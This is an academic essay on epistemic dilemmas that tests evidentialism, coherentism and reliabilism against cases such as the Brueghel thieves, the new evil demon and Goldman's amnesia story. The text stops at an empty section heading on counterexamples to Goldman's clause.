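# Epistemic dilemmas as tests of evidentialism, coherentism and reliabilism

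## Three accounts of justification and what an epistemic dilemma is

An epistemic dilemma is a situation in which a thinker breaks some requirement on belief whatever she believes. Moral philosophers since Plato have argued about situations in which every available action looks wrong, but epistemologists, who study knowledge and justified belief, took up their own version only recently. *Epistemic Dilemmas*, Hughes's guide to the literature, gives an example. Jack, a first-year logic student, believes that the flowers in his garden will blossom soon, because spring is near and flowers blossom in spring. His reasoning uses modus ponens (if p then q; p; therefore q). Then his logic teacher argues in class that modus ponens is a bad way to reason. The teacher is wrong, but Jack cannot quite follow the argument and has no cause to doubt it. If he keeps his belief about the flowers, he ignores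 a credible warning about how he reached it. If he drops the belief, he gives up something that follows by elementary logic from two things he has good reason to believe.

Some philosophers think that Jack should keep his belief, others that he should give it up, and others that he goes wrong either way. Part of the disagreement is about what makes a belief justified. Evidentialists say this depends on the believer's evidence, coherentists on how well the belief fits with her other beliefs, and reliabilists on whether the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs.

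### Attitudes and their justification

To believe a proposition is to take it to be true, and to disbelieve it is to take it to be false. To suspend judgement is to consider a proposition and neither believe nor disbelieve it, so someone who has never thought about it has not suspended judgement. Philosophers call belief, disbelief and suspension of judgement doxastic attitudes. A credence is a degree of confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. For example, someone who knows only that a coin is fair should have a credence of 0.5 that it will land heads. People believe many things with a credence below 1, and most epistemologists think this is reasonable.

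A justified belief is one that is epistemically proper to hold, whether or not it is true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Justification* gives the example of physicists in the late 1700s, who were justified in believing Newton's physics because they had excellent reasons to, even though Einstein later showed that it was wrong.

Having justification to believe something is also different from believing it in a justified way. Someone may have ample evidence that her business will survive the year and yet believe it only because she cannot bear the alternative. Epistemologists say she has propositional justification, because she has good reason to believe the proposition, but lacks doxastic justification, because she does not base her belief on that reason. The difference matters for dilemmas because a thinker might keep propositional justification while losing any chance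 of doxastic justification.

### Evidentialism

*Evidentialism* (Feldman and Conee, 1985) gives the standard statement of evidentialism, which is that an attitude towards a proposition is justified for a person at a time if and only if having that attitude fits the evidence she has at that time. The thesis covers disbelief and suspended judgement as well as belief. A person who looks at a green lawn in daylight has evidence that fits believing that something green is in front of her. Nobody has evidence about whether the number of ducks in the world is even or odd, so suspending judgement fits. The taste of sugar is evidence that fits disbelieving that sugar is sour. Feldman and Conee count both sensory experiences and beliefs as evidence, and they allow that stronger evidence may call for a stronger attitude.

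This is a thesis about propositional justification. For doxastic justification, Feldman and Conee use a second notion, well-foundedness. An attitude is well-founded if it is justified in the sense just given and the person holds it on the basis of evidence that it fits, without ignoring any wider body of her evidence that it does not fit. They illustrate the need for this notion with an example from Hilary Kornblith. Alfred is justified in believing p and in believing that if p then q. He also believes q, but only because he likes the sound of the sentence. Believing q is justified for Alfred, but his belief is not well-founded.

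The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidentialism* treats the evidentialist thesis as the core of a family of theories, which differ over what counts as evidence, when a person has it and how much support is enough. Suppose that fifteen years ago a man heard reliable testimony that a newscaster nearly always gets things wrong. The testimony is still stored in his memory, but he cannot recall it, and he judges the newscaster reliable because most newscasters are. His belief is unjustified if his evidence includes stored memories, but it may be justified if his evidence includes only what he can easily call to mind. So a verdict called "evidentialist" in a hard case often follows from only one version of evidentialism.

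### Coherentism

People usually justify a belief by citing another belief, which needs its own justification. Foundationalists end this regress with basic beliefs that need no support from others. In *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985), Laurence BonJour rejected the idea that justification runs in a chain. He held that justification belongs first to a whole system of beliefs, and that a particular belief about the world is justified by its place in a coherent system.

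The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* sets out BonJour's five criteria of coherence, which come to this:

1. A system of beliefs is coherent only if it is logically consistent.
2. It is more coherent the greater its probabilistic consistency. (A person who believes p, and also believes that p is extremely improbable, does badly here.)
3. Inferential connections among the beliefs add to its coherence, and they add more the more numerous and the stronger they are.
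4. Its coherence falls to the extent that it splits into subsystems with few inferential links between them.
5. Its coherence falls with the number of unexplained anomalies in what the person believes.

Logical consistency is a condition that a system either meets or fails, whereas the other criteria in this list raise or lower its score. On a strict reading, one contradiction makes the whole system incoherent, however well the rest hangs together. Plantinga, in *BonJourian Coherentism*, points out that a person can try her hardest for a lifetime and still not achieve consistency, and mentions the logician Gottlob Frege, whose own system turned out to contain a contradiction. Coherentists can make this standard less severe by dividing a person's beliefs into several systems, so that a contradiction in her beliefs about set theory does not count against her belief that she is in pain.

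BonJour required more than coherence, since even a novel can be coherent. The system of beliefs must also attribute reliability to a reasonable variety of beliefs that arise without inference, such as those of perception and introspection. BonJour called this the Observation Requirement, and Plantinga uses the same name. The system must also stay coherent and fairly stable over the long run, and the believer must have some grasp, perhaps only implicit, that her beliefs meet these conditions.

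BonJour gave no rule for combining the five criteria into one score, so it is often unclear which of two systems is more coherent. He later abandoned the theory, and in 1999 he called coherentism "pretty obviously untenable, indeed hopeless" (quoted in Norton 2020, *Coherentism and the Material Theory of Induction*). Norton still regards the 1985 book as the best statement of the view. That version is the one worth testing because its criteria are definite enough to be shown wrong.

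### Reliabilism

In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) started from faulty ways of forming beliefs, such as wishful thinking, guesswork, hasty generalisation and confused reasoning. These often produce errors, while perception, memory, introspection and good reasoning mostly produce truths. Goldman proposed that the reliability of the process that causes a belief determines whether the belief is justified. The process need not be perfect, but he declined to say exactly how reliable it must be, because he thought the ordinary notion of justification is also vague on this point.

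An excellent reasoner who starts from false premises will reach many false conclusions through no fault in the reasoning. Goldman therefore judges inference and memory by conditional reliability, the proportion of true beliefs among a process's outputs when its inputs are true. Suppose a reasoner draws 100 conclusions, 60 from true premises and 40 from premises that include a falsehood. If 57 of the 60 and 5 of the 40 are true, the reasoner is right 62 per cent of the time overall, but the conditional reliability of the reasoning is 57 out of 60, or 95 per cent.

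The theory then has two main principles. A belief that comes from a process with no beliefs among its inputs, as in simple perception, is justified if the process is reliable. A belief that comes from other beliefs is justified if the process is conditionally reliable and those other beliefs are themselves justified. Jack's inference does as well as any inference could on this measure, since modus ponens never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. (Goldman adds a clause for people who have evidence against what they reliably believe.)

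Justification on this account depends on a belief's history. A woman who learned a date from a good source can still be justified in believing it after she has forgotten the source, even if she cannot say why she believes it. On evidentialism and coherentism, at least in the forms above, justification depends mainly on the believer's present state of mind. Goldman is mainly concerned with doxastic justification, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008). He defines propositional justification in terms of it, so that a person has justification to believe p if she has available a reliable operation that, applied to her present state of mind, would lead her to a justified belief in p.

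Reliabilism has difficulty specifying which process produced a belief. Feldman and Conee describe a man, Jones, who sees a luminous frisbee outside his window. He clearly remembers giving one to his daughter, but he likes the idea of visitors from space and manages to believe that he is seeing a flying saucer. His belief could be attributed to vision, which is reliable, or to believing something against one's own clear evidence, which is unreliable. Goldman admitted that he had no precise rule for choosing. A reliabilist verdict on a contested case therefore depends on how well the choice of process can be defended.

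The three accounts are partly compatible. An evidentialist can adopt a coherentist view of what it is for evidence to support a belief, and some philosophers have combined evidentialism with reliabilism.

### Coherentism and coherence requirements

Coherentism is a theory of where justification comes from, so it is much stronger than a coherence requirement, which forbids a combination of attitudes without specifying which of them to drop. One such requirement forbids believing both p and not-p. Another, the enkratic requirement, forbids holding an attitude while believing that one's evidence does not support it. A person can accept these requirements without being a coherentist. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology* explains why with three beliefs: that Joan is sitting, that 2 + 2 = 4, and that tomorrow is Wednesday. These beliefs do not clash, so they are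 not incoherent, but they do not support one another either, so a coherentist would not call them coherent. A ban on incoherence permits them and leaves open where their justification comes from.

Worsnip's *Evidence-Coherence Conflicts Revisited* distinguishes substantive rationality from structural rationality. Substantive rationality is responding correctly to one's reasons, which for belief are chiefly one's evidence. Structural rationality is having attitudes that fit together. A person can be structurally rational but substantively irrational. For example, a woman who knows what the experts have said but denies that human activity is changing the climate believes against decisive evidence, yet her beliefs may be entirely consistent, and she may sincerely think that the evidence supports her view.

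### Conflicts and strict dilemmas

Epistemologists disagree about how to use the word "dilemma", and some of their disputes are mostly about the word. Hughes cites David Christensen, who holds that a person with misleading evidence about her own reasoning may be rationally required both to believe something and not to believe it. Christensen calls this a dilemma, although he thinks giving up the belief is less irrational. Mona Simion, in *Epistemic Oughts and Epistemic Dilemmas*, would not call it one, because for her a situation is a dilemma only if neither of the conflicting norms takes precedence.

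Simion describes several ways in which one norm can take precedence over another. It may outweigh the other. A man who stops to save a drowning child breaks his promise to be at lunch by noon, but he clearly does what he should. New information may also cancel a reason, as when a traveller learns that the person who told her the train time is a compulsive liar. Or one norm may derive from the other. George, who habitually breaks promises, has promised to phone a colleague at a fixed hour and intends to be late, but his watch is wrong and he calls exactly on time. He has not acted as a promise-keeper would, but he has kept his promise, and Simion takes keeping promises to be the primary norm. Her model of a real dilemma is William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, in which a mother in Auschwitz must choose which of her two children will die, and will lose both if she refuses.

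Worsnip stipulates a useful distinction between conflicts and strict dilemmas. A *conflict* is a situation in which two requirements cannot both be met. A *strict dilemma* is a conflict in which no option is best overall. On these definitions, Christensen's case is a conflict but not a strict dilemma, so there is no need to argue over whether to call it a dilemma.

A conflict, as defined, is between requirements, so having reasons on both sides of a question is not enough. Worsnip remarks that the momentary thrill of jumping from a fifty-storey building would be some reason to jump, but nothing requires him to. A reason that new information has cancelled does not create a conflict either, so Simion's traveller is not in one. Clashes between belief and welfare are also a separate matter. Feldman and Conee discuss a wife who has fairly good evidence that her husband is unfaithful but would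 be better off not believing it. She ought epistemically to believe it and prudentially not to, but they see no threat to evidentialism in this because the two oughts concern different questions.

### The form of a test

A case puts pressure on a theory of justification by way of an argument with three premises:

1. The verdict: the theory implies that a certain attitude is justified for the thinker.
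2. The bridging premise: if an attitude is justified for her, she ought to hold it.
3. The second requirement: she ought not to hold that attitude.

Together these yield a conflict. If the attitude is belief, disbelieving and suspending judgement both violate the requirement to believe, and believing violates the second requirement, so the thinker has no permissible option. The argument fails without the bridging premise, because "justified" might only mean "permitted", and a thinker who declines to do something permitted violates no requirement.

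The three accounts differ on whether justification carries an "ought". Feldman and Conee accept the bridging premise outright. They write that "being epistemically obligatory is equivalent to being epistemically justified", which yields the evidential requirement to hold the attitudes that one's total evidence supports. But they call the equivalence a further thesis and insist that their definition of justification does not itself require anyone to believe anything, so someone could reject the equivalence and remain an evidentialist. BonJour ties justification to responsibility: a responsible thinker, very roughly, holds "all and only" the beliefs that she has good reason to regard as true. The word "all" supplies the bridge because it requires her to hold those beliefs, in addition to avoiding unsupported ones. Goldman's principles include no such requirement. They state when a belief is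 justified, and he treats propositional justification as a matter of what is suitable for a person to believe, which sounds more like permission than demand. A reliabilist therefore has to take on an extra commitment before most of these arguments apply to her.

The bridging premise also needs a limit, because nobody can believe everything her evidence supports. Simion, who likewise equates justification with obligation, restricts the obligation to what a person is in a position to know, given her limited capacities. For testing theories, we can use a simpler limit and apply the premise only to questions the thinker is considering.

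Jack's case shows how a theorist can reply. She may deny the verdict, as Feldman and Conee in effect do. They imagine that Alfred has come across evidence against modus ponens, perhaps from a logical paradox, and conclude that he would then not be justified in believing q. The teacher's word is likewise part of Jack's total evidence. A reliabilist might accept the verdict but deny the bridge, holding that Jack's belief is justified but that nothing obliges him to keep it. Others reject the second requirement and think that Jack may disregard the warning because his reasoning was in fact good.

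A theorist can also accept both requirements and deny that they conflict. Hughes reports the suggestion, which Clayton Littlejohn makes about a different case, that the two requirements involve different senses of "ought", so there is no single sense in which a person ought both to believe and not to believe something. Where the second requirement is one of coherence, a theorist can appeal to what Worsnip calls the Guarantee Hypothesis, which says that whenever a set of attitudes is incoherent, at least one of them already lacks adequate support. If this hypothesis, which Worsnip thinks is false, were true, evidence could never require a combination of attitudes that coherence forbids.

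The last reply is to accept the conflict and then say whether it is a strict dilemma. Many philosophers regard this as a defeat, and some argue that dilemmas are impossible. Feldman and Conee are less worried than most about demands that people cannot meet. They observe that some teachers set a standard for an A that most of their students cannot reach, and that it is still a standard. But this remark concerns attitudes beyond a person's abilities, and accepting demands that conflict with each other is a further step.

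How much a conflict counts against a theory depends on where the second requirement comes from. Sometimes the theory generates the conflict by itself. Feldman and Conee's definition does not guarantee that some attitude will always fit the evidence. If, in some cases, belief, disbelief and suspended judgement all fail to fit, a person who ought to hold only fitting attitudes goes wrong whichever she adopts. Other conflicts arise only when a critic adds a requirement from outside the theory, such as the rule that one should believe only what one knows. Evidentialism contains no such rule, so an evidentialist can reject it without changing her theory.

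A requirement can be part of one account of justification but not another. An evidentialist faced with beliefs that are each well supported but jointly inconsistent may answer that her account never required consistency. BonJour could not have given that answer, because consistency is the first of his conditions for coherence.

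## Thieves with a perfect forgery

In *Epistemic Dilemmas Defended*, Hughes (2021) adapts a case from a true story and asks what the thieves in it ought to believe. One night in March, a gang breaks into a church in a small town in northern Italy to steal *The Crucifixion*, a painting by Pieter Brueghel the Younger. They take the painting from its frame and celebrate at their boss's house, expecting a large ransom. But the police had heard about the plan, hidden a camera in the church and hung an identical-looking replica. The real painting is in a vault at the Uffizi in Florence.

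The thieves believe that they have a Brueghel, and all their evidence supports this. They know that the painting hung in that church, they took what was in its usual place, and it looks exactly right. By the evidential requirement, they ought to believe it. But the belief is false, and some philosophers hold that belief is also subject to one of these norms:

- *The truth norm*: one ought not to believe p if p is not true.
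- *The knowledge norm*: one ought not to believe p if one does not know p.

The knowledge norm is stricter than the truth norm, because knowledge requires truth and a belief that is true only by luck isn't knowledge. Suppose the police's "replica" was, unknown to anyone, a second version by Brueghel. The thieves would then satisfy the truth norm but still break the knowledge norm. In Hughes's version, they break both norms if they believe, and they break the evidential requirement if they disbelieve or suspend judgement.

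The thieves might escape the dilemma by taking no attitude. Hughes (2017), in *Dilemmic Epistemology*, credits Clayton Littlejohn with the suggestion that rationality forbids irrational attitudes but never requires anyone to form a rational one. Accepting this means rejecting the bridging premise that a person ought to hold the attitude that is justified for her. Hughes replies with a more everyday case, in which a burglar has swapped your favourite mug for a perfect copy. You want to drink your tea from that mug and are looking at what seems to be it, so having no view on whether it is your mug would make no sense. The thieves can hardly ignore the question either, because they are about to demand a ransom.

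The thieves' belief is justified on all three accounts. It fits their evidence, it coheres with everything else they believe, and it comes from memory, vision and ordinary inference, which are reliable in a world where the police rarely swap paintings. (A critic could describe the process more narrowly, as identifying paintings in a church that the police have rigged, and call it unreliable, which raises the difficulty about specifying processes again.) A case that separates the accounts needs a much larger deception.

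### The new evil demon problem

Descartes asked what he could know if a demon were deceiving him about everything. Keith Lehrer and Stewart Cohen adapted the case in 1983, and Cohen's 1984 paper made it a standard objection to reliabilism. Suppose a woman's experiences, apparent memories and habits of reasoning are exactly like yours, but a demon causes her experiences and nothing around her is as it seems. Is she justified in believing that there is a table in front of her?

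Goldman's simple reliabilism implies that she is not:

1. Her belief comes from perception, without other beliefs as inputs, so it is justified only if her perception is reliable.
2. Her perception is reliable only if it tends to produce true beliefs in the world she lives in.
3. In her world it produces almost none.
4. So her belief about the table is unjustified.
5. Her inferences may be impeccable, but their premises are unjustified, so whatever she infers from her perceptual beliefs is unjustified too.

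Evidentialists who follow Feldman and Conee reach the opposite verdict. Her experiences and beliefs match yours, so if your belief about the table fits your evidence, hers fits her evidence. BonJour's coherentism leads to the same verdict. Her beliefs are as consistent, well connected and stable as yours, and like yours they include the belief that perception is reliable. In her case that belief is false, but BonJour does not require it to be true.

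Evidentialists and coherentists therefore treat the case as a refutation of reliabilism, which implies that the victim is less justified than you are. They hold that she is equally justified. This premise rests on an intuition, but according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem*, many people are convinced that the victim knows nothing about her surroundings and yet is no less justified than we are.

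A comparison makes the intuition harder to dismiss. Suppose the demon has a second victim, who believes he will soon be rich because he wants to be. Simple reliabilism counts both his belief and the woman's belief about the table as unjustified, because both come from unreliable processes. But she is clearly doing something better than he is, and even a philosopher who denies that she is justified must explain the difference.

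### Repairs to reliabilism

In *Epistemology and Cognition* (1986), Goldman tried to repair the theory by measuring a process by how it performs in "normal worlds", meaning possible worlds that fit our general beliefs about the actual one. Perception is reliable in such worlds, so the victim is justified. But this makes justification depend on what people happen to believe. If we all thought that the stars govern human affairs, astrology would do well in normal worlds, and astrologers' predictions would be justified however often they failed in the actual world. It is also unclear which of our general beliefs should count, and Goldman soon gave up the proposal.

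Later versions appeal to the normal conditions for using a process instead of to our beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one by Peter Graham, who ties justification to the function that perception acquired through its history. Perception acquired its function in conditions without demons, so the victim's perception counts as reliable. This account fits a victim whom the demon kidnapped from an ordinary life, but not obviously one whom the demon created an hour ago, with no ancestors and no history, though she seems just as justified.

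In "Strong and Weak Justification" (1988), Goldman distinguished two kinds of justification. A belief is strongly justified if it comes from a reliable process. It is weakly justified if it comes from an unreliable process but the believer neither thinks the process unreliable nor has any way of finding out that it is. The demon's victim has only weak justification. This lets the reliabilist agree in part both with those who call the victim justified and with those who don't. But weak justification is a very modest status, which Goldman also gives to members of an ancient culture who rely on astrology and oracles because they know no better. Most people who feel that the victim is justified think her belief in the table is better justified than beliefs formed that way.

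Goldman then turned to how people judge whether a belief is justified. He suggested in 1992 that they carry mental lists of good and bad ways of forming beliefs, based on how those methods perform in the actual world, and call a belief justified if its source is on the good list. Vision is on the good list, so we call the victim justified even after hearing about the demon. This may well be how people arrive at the intuition, but it does not show whether the intuition is correct.

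A more direct repair is to judge reliability by the actual world. Juan Comesaña proposed in 2002 that "she is justified" has two readings, one about whether her process is reliable in our world and the other about whether it is reliable in hers. The sentence is true on the first reading and false on the second, which would explain why people are inclined towards both answers. But suppose the demon is deceiving us. The actual world is then the demon's world, so perception is unreliable on both readings and none of our perceptual beliefs are justified. The original intuition was that deception makes no difference to justification, and it should hold for us as much as for an imaginary woman.

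Comesaña later combined reliabilism with evidentialism. According to this view, a person's belief that p is justified if and only if:

1. she has some evidence e; and
2. her belief is based on e, and either
   - (a) e includes no beliefs, and producing a belief that p based on e is actually reliable; or
   - (b) e includes beliefs, all of them justified, and producing a belief that p based on e is conditionally actually reliable.

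The victim's evidence is her experience of a table. Believing in a table on the basis of such an experience is reliable in the actual world, so she is justified under clause (a). The thieves rely on other beliefs, so clause (b) applies to them. The view has other attractions. It makes the choice of process less arbitrary, because the relevant process is always believing this proposition on this evidence. It also denies justification to a clairvoyant who has reliable hunches but no evidence for them.

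The mixture has a drawback, since Goldman wanted to explain justification without using notions such as evidence, and Comesaña has to say what it is to have evidence. His answer to the demon case also depends on the word "actually". If we are the victims, clause (a) fails for us and the problem returns. Goldman's own 2011 hybrid requires both that the total evidence support a belief and that a reliable process produce it. The woman meets the first condition but fails the second, unless we again measure reliability in a world other than hers.

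On simple reliabilism, the victim faces no conflict, because her belief is false and unjustified and she would do better without it. The repairs that make her belief justified also put her in the thieves' position, because she then has a justified belief that the truth norm forbids.

### Excuses

Some philosophers reply that the victim's belief is not justified. Timothy Williamson and Littlejohn hold that she breaks the norm of belief but has an excellent excuse. On their view, the thieves too make only a blameless error. Hughes thinks they are not to blame for their belief but adds that "only wrongdoing needs excusing", so an excuse is different from permission.

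Williamson supports this reply by claiming that a person's evidence is what she knows. You know that there is a table in front of you, while the victim knows at most that there seems to be one, so she has less evidence than you and her belief has less support. Kelly (2025), in *The New Evil Demon Problem and the Nature of Evidence*, treats the demon as a challenge to this account of evidence as well as to reliabilism, since it is hard to accept that two people with the same experiences have such different evidence. The account also does not remove the conflict for the thieves, whose considerable knowledge about the church and the painting makes it very probable that they have a Brueghel.

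Williamson uses a hierarchy of norms to explain why the victim who trusts her eyes has an excuse that a wishful thinker lacks. The primary norm might be to keep one's promises, the secondary norm to be the sort of person who keeps them, and the tertiary norm to do what such a person would do. For belief, the tertiary norm is to believe as someone with good habits of belief would in the same situation, which the woman does and the wishful thinker does not. Dykstra, in *What is the tertiary norm of belief?*, reports that Williamson counts a belief as justified if it satisfies the primary norm and as merely excused if it satisfies only the tertiary one. To show that meeting the tertiary norm does not justify a belief, Williamson uses examples of beliefs that seem unjustified even though they satisfy it. Dykstra objects that these beliefs do not satisfy the norm once we state it carefully, so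 Williamson needs a different argument.

Jessica Brown has objected that Williamson's account excuses some reckless believers, and Littlejohn's *A justification for excuses* responds to her. The more basic difficulty is that, on the excuse view, a thief who suspends judgement out of sheer perversity does what he ought to do, although we can blame him for it. Most epistemologists would say that he is making a mistake, and they reject the knowledge norm.

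### Two oughts, or one that takes priority

Littlejohn distinguishes two senses of "ought" for cases like this one. A man of six foot three is tall for a philosopher but not for a professional basketball player, and there is no further question of whether he is simply tall. Likewise, the thieves ought to believe by the standard of rationality and ought not to by the standard of knowledge, and there is no further question of what they ought to believe overall. Hughes denies that this distinction avoids the dilemma. On Littlejohn's view, the thieves still face a conflict but not a strict dilemma, because he rejects any overall ranking of their options.

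Simion has suggested that knowledge takes priority. In *Epistemic Oughts and Epistemic Dilemmas* she illustrates how this might work with the case of George, who keeps his promise only because his watch is wrong. She points out that we call George morally lucky, which would be odd unless keeping the promise mattered more than acting as a promise-keeper would. We would also call the perverse thief lucky, since he avoids a false belief that he had every reason to hold. But calling someone lucky may only be a comment on the result, as when a man wins the lottery with his rent money even though he should not have bought the tickets.

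One could instead give priority to rationality. Hughes rejects both rankings, arguing that there is no common measure for how bad it is to hold an irrational belief and how bad it is to hold one that falls short of knowledge. In *Dilemmic Epistemology*, Hughes concludes that the thinker faces a strict dilemma, because the thinker is required to believe and required not to, and neither requirement outweighs the other. Hughes argues that this view keeps both norms binding and needs no special senses of "ought". The strength of the argument depends on how badly the alternatives do and on whether general objections to dilemmas succeed.

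Hughes also defends the truth norm by arguing that without it we could not explain why it is irrational to believe something one knows to be false. This argument is not very convincing. A person who knows that p is false has conclusive evidence against p, so the evidential requirement already forbids her to believe it. An evidentialist can say that truth is the aim of belief and that someone who misses the aim need not have broken a rule.

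### Single beliefs and belief-forming systems

Williamson's *Epistemological Ambivalence* offers a better reason for keeping both standards, based on the function of beliefs. A thirsty animal that believes there is water by the trees goes there to drink, and if the belief is false, the animal finds none. Williamson infers that the function of beliefs is at least to supply truths to act on, so a false belief is defective in roughly the way that a heart is defective if it cannot pump blood. But an animal with no beliefs would have nothing to guide it, which is a defect in its whole system for forming beliefs. A good system must be open to acquiring beliefs, and so must risk acquiring false ones.

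He compares this with a communication system, where the failure is local if lightning garbles one message and global if the system is prone to garbling messages or receiving none. A brain in a vat that is fed false experiences fails locally but not globally, because its particular beliefs are false but it still has dispositions that would yield knowledge in better conditions. Another brain in a vat might fail globally but not locally, if it is so paralysed by sceptical doubt that it refuses to believe that it is not in a vat. It avoids a false belief, but only because of a habit that would normally prevent it from gaining a great deal of knowledge. The perverse thief is in much the same position.

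This explains the demon case better than most of the repairs do. The woman's dispositions are good and the wishful thinker's are bad, even though both have false beliefs. Simple reliabilism also assesses a general way of forming beliefs, but it judges that method by its results in the demon's world, so it can't distinguish the two people. Williamson can distinguish them without calling the woman's belief justified.

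Williamson also describes a conflict that does not depend on dispositions. Suppose you should water the plants if and only if they need it. You can follow this norm only by using your evidence, so it gives rise to a second norm, that you should water them if you have good evidence that they need it. He sets the standard for good evidence fairly low, at perhaps 80 per cent probability, so good evidence can mislead. If you have good evidence that the plants need water but they don't, you break the first norm by watering them and the second by not watering them. The thieves' predicament has the same structure.

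Williamson rejects the argument that the second norm replaces the first because evidence is all that anyone has to go on. People can also be mistaken about what their evidence supports, so the same reasoning would replace the second norm with one about having good evidence that one has good evidence, and so on without end. This is a strong objection to an evidentialist who rejects the truth norm only because the thieves could not have known they were breaking it, but it does not work against an evidentialist who holds that justification is simply a matter of fitting the evidence and that truth is a separate kind of success.

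### Whether the error reflects badly on the thieves

In *Embracing Epistemic Dilemmas*, Christensen (2021) accepts that there are epistemic dilemmas but does not count this case among the ones that matter. He compares it to that of a nurse who gives a patient what all the evidence indicates is medicine, when someone has undetectably swapped it for poison. The nurse's action does not reflect badly on him, and nobody would call his situation a moral dilemma. Christensen is interested in dilemmas in which every option violates a standard that describes how a well-functioning thinker behaves, and believing a well-supported falsehood violates no such standard.

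Hughes argues that this position is hard to combine with Christensen's view of cases like Jack's, in which a person receives a misleading warning about his own reasoning. Philosophers usually reject the knowledge norm because people cannot always tell what it requires, because complying with it would sometimes be irrational, and because we praise rather than blame those who break it reasonably. But someone who thinks Jack is in a dilemma holds that he ought to go on trusting modus ponens, even though he cannot tell that he ought to, it would be irrational to ignore his teacher, and we would think well of him for listening. Such a person already accepts that a norm can be genuine despite all three problems. Hughes finds it unclear what reason there could be for accepting one kind of dilemma and rejecting the other, but does not claim that doing so is strictly inconsistent.

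Christensen has a reason for setting the thieves aside that is not among the three Hughes answers. If Jack gives up his belief about the flowers, his beliefs no longer respect a simple logical relation. Failing to respect logic is generally a flaw in a thinker, even when a particular thinker has an excuse, whereas having a false belief generally is not. The disagreement is therefore over whether epistemic norms assess only thinkers or also beliefs. If they assess only thinkers, Christensen is right to set the thieves aside. If they also assess beliefs, as Williamson's account of function implies, the thieves' belief is defective however well they reasoned.

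### If both standards are genuine

If the evidential requirement and the truth norm are both genuine, no theory that allows justified false beliefs can guarantee that a justified thinker meets every requirement on belief. Evidentialism, coherentism and reliabilism all allow such beliefs, so the conflict between the two norms does not favour any of them. None of the three produces this conflict without the truth norm.

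They are not equally exposed to it, however. Feldman and Conee accept the bridging premise, and BonJour in effect does too, so on either view the thieves ought to believe what the truth norm forbids. A reliabilist can reject that premise and say that the thieves may suspend judgement without breaking any rule, but she then has to accept that the perverse thief does nothing wrong.

The only way to rule out the conflict altogether is to hold that a justified belief must be true. Littlejohn (2020), in *Justification knowledge and normality*, lists John McDowell and Williamson among the defenders of such a view. It implies that neither the thieves nor the demon's victim is justified, and that we can explain what is right about their beliefs only by appeal to excuses.

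## A man told that his accurate memories are false

Whereas the thieves had excellent evidence for something false, Goldman describes a man, Jones, who has excellent evidence against something true. Jones's parents tell him that he had amnesia when he was seven and later developed false memories of that year. They have made the story up, and his memories are accurate. Jones has every reason to trust his parents, but he goes on believing what he seems to remember.

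Goldman thinks that Jones's beliefs about that year are plainly unjustified, yet his own two principles imply that they are justified. Jones saw certain things when he was seven and has remembered them since, and both perception and memory are reliable. The parents' story played no part in producing his beliefs, so it doesn't affect how reliably he formed them. (A narrower description of the process, such as trusting memory while ignoring a credible warning, might change the verdict.) A *defeater* is information that defeats a belief, meaning that it removes the justification the belief would otherwise have.

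### Jones, Maud and Norman

BonJour used similar cases against reliabilism in 1980. Maud believes, for no good reason, that she is clairvoyant, and she keeps believing it after her friends and relatives show her a great deal of scientific evidence that clairvoyance is impossible. Her power leads her to believe that the President is in New York. Norman forms the same belief through the same power, but he has no evidence for or against clairvoyance, either in general or in his own case. Both beliefs are true, and both people's powers are completely reliable.

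Simple reliabilism counts Jones, Maud and Norman as justified, because a reliable process produced each belief.

Evidentialism counts none of them as justified. Jones's memories support his beliefs, but his total evidence, which includes what his parents told him, does not. Maud relies on a power that her evidence indicates nobody has. Norman has no evidence about where the President is, so he should suspend judgement. This verdict is less secure if an experience accompanies his hunches. Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, imagines that each hunch brings an image to Norman's mind or a ringing to his ears, and asks why that experience should not count as evidence.

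BonJour's coherentism requires a believer to have some grasp that her beliefs are reliable. BonJour argues that Norman is irrational whether or not he believes he is clairvoyant. If Norman does believe it, he believes it for no reason, and his belief about the President depends on it. If he doesn't, then as far as he can tell he has no way of knowing where the President is, and he should dismiss the idea as a hunch. The first half of this argument also applies to Maud.

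Jones is a harder case for a coherentist. If he believes that his parents are honest and well informed, their story clashes with his beliefs about his childhood. But suppose he has decided, without any grounds, that they are joking. His beliefs, including the belief that his memory is sound, may then fit together quite well. His belief that they are joking may have few links to his other beliefs about them, which makes the system less coherent, but perhaps not by much. A coherentist can criticise Jones for ignoring evidence only to the extent that the evidence is reflected in his beliefs.

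### Goldman's clause

The most obvious repair is to require that Jones also be justified in believing that his process is reliable. Goldman could not use it, because he wanted to explain justification in non-epistemic terms, such as cause, truth and frequency. Requiring only that Jones believe his process is reliable would not help, because he may well believe this despite what his parents say. Goldman also considered requiring that a reliable process produce this belief. But animals and small children have no beliefs about where their beliefs come from, so they could not meet this requirement, and he thought they surely have some justified beliefs.

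His solution looks at what Jones failed to do. A belief is justified if:

1. a reliable process produced it; and
2. no other reliable or conditionally reliable process was available to the person that would have led her not to hold the belief, had she used it as well.

A belief that meets the first condition but not the second is defeated. Jones remembers his parents' story and has excellent reason to trust them. Working out what follows from evidence one has is a conditionally reliable process, and Jones could have used it. If he had, he would have suspended judgement about what happened when he was seven, so his beliefs are defeated. Goldman admits that Jones would have lost some true beliefs this way, but Jones could not have known that.

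The clause applies to Maud in the same way, since she could have thought through the scientific evidence. It seems to leave Norman's belief justified, because he has nothing to think through. Goldman replied in 1986 that this description of Norman is hard to take seriously, because a grown man with such a power would probably have noticed himself forming inexplicable beliefs that turned out to be true. Norman has noticed no such beliefs, which is evidence that he lacks the power.

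To test this reply, Beddor imagines Norman as a baby whose clairvoyance leads him to believe that his father is in the kitchen. The baby has had no time to look for signs of his power, so their absence is not evidence against it. Beddor is inclined to think that the baby's belief is justified, but allows that others may find it less justified than the baby's beliefs from sight and hearing. BonJour would presumably deny that this belief is justified, but the baby doesn't grasp that his eyes are reliable either, so BonJour's requirement seems to imply that his visual beliefs are unjustified too.

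Goldman admitted he was unsure what makes a process "available". He wondered whether scientific methods were available to people who lived before science existed. He excluded gathering new evidence, since a belief can be justified even if further research would overturn it. He meant processes such as recalling old evidence and assessing what it implies. He wrote that Jones failed to use a process that he "could and should have used", but the clause covers only what Jones could have used. Adding "should" would bring an epistemic term back into the theory.

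### Counterexamples to the clause

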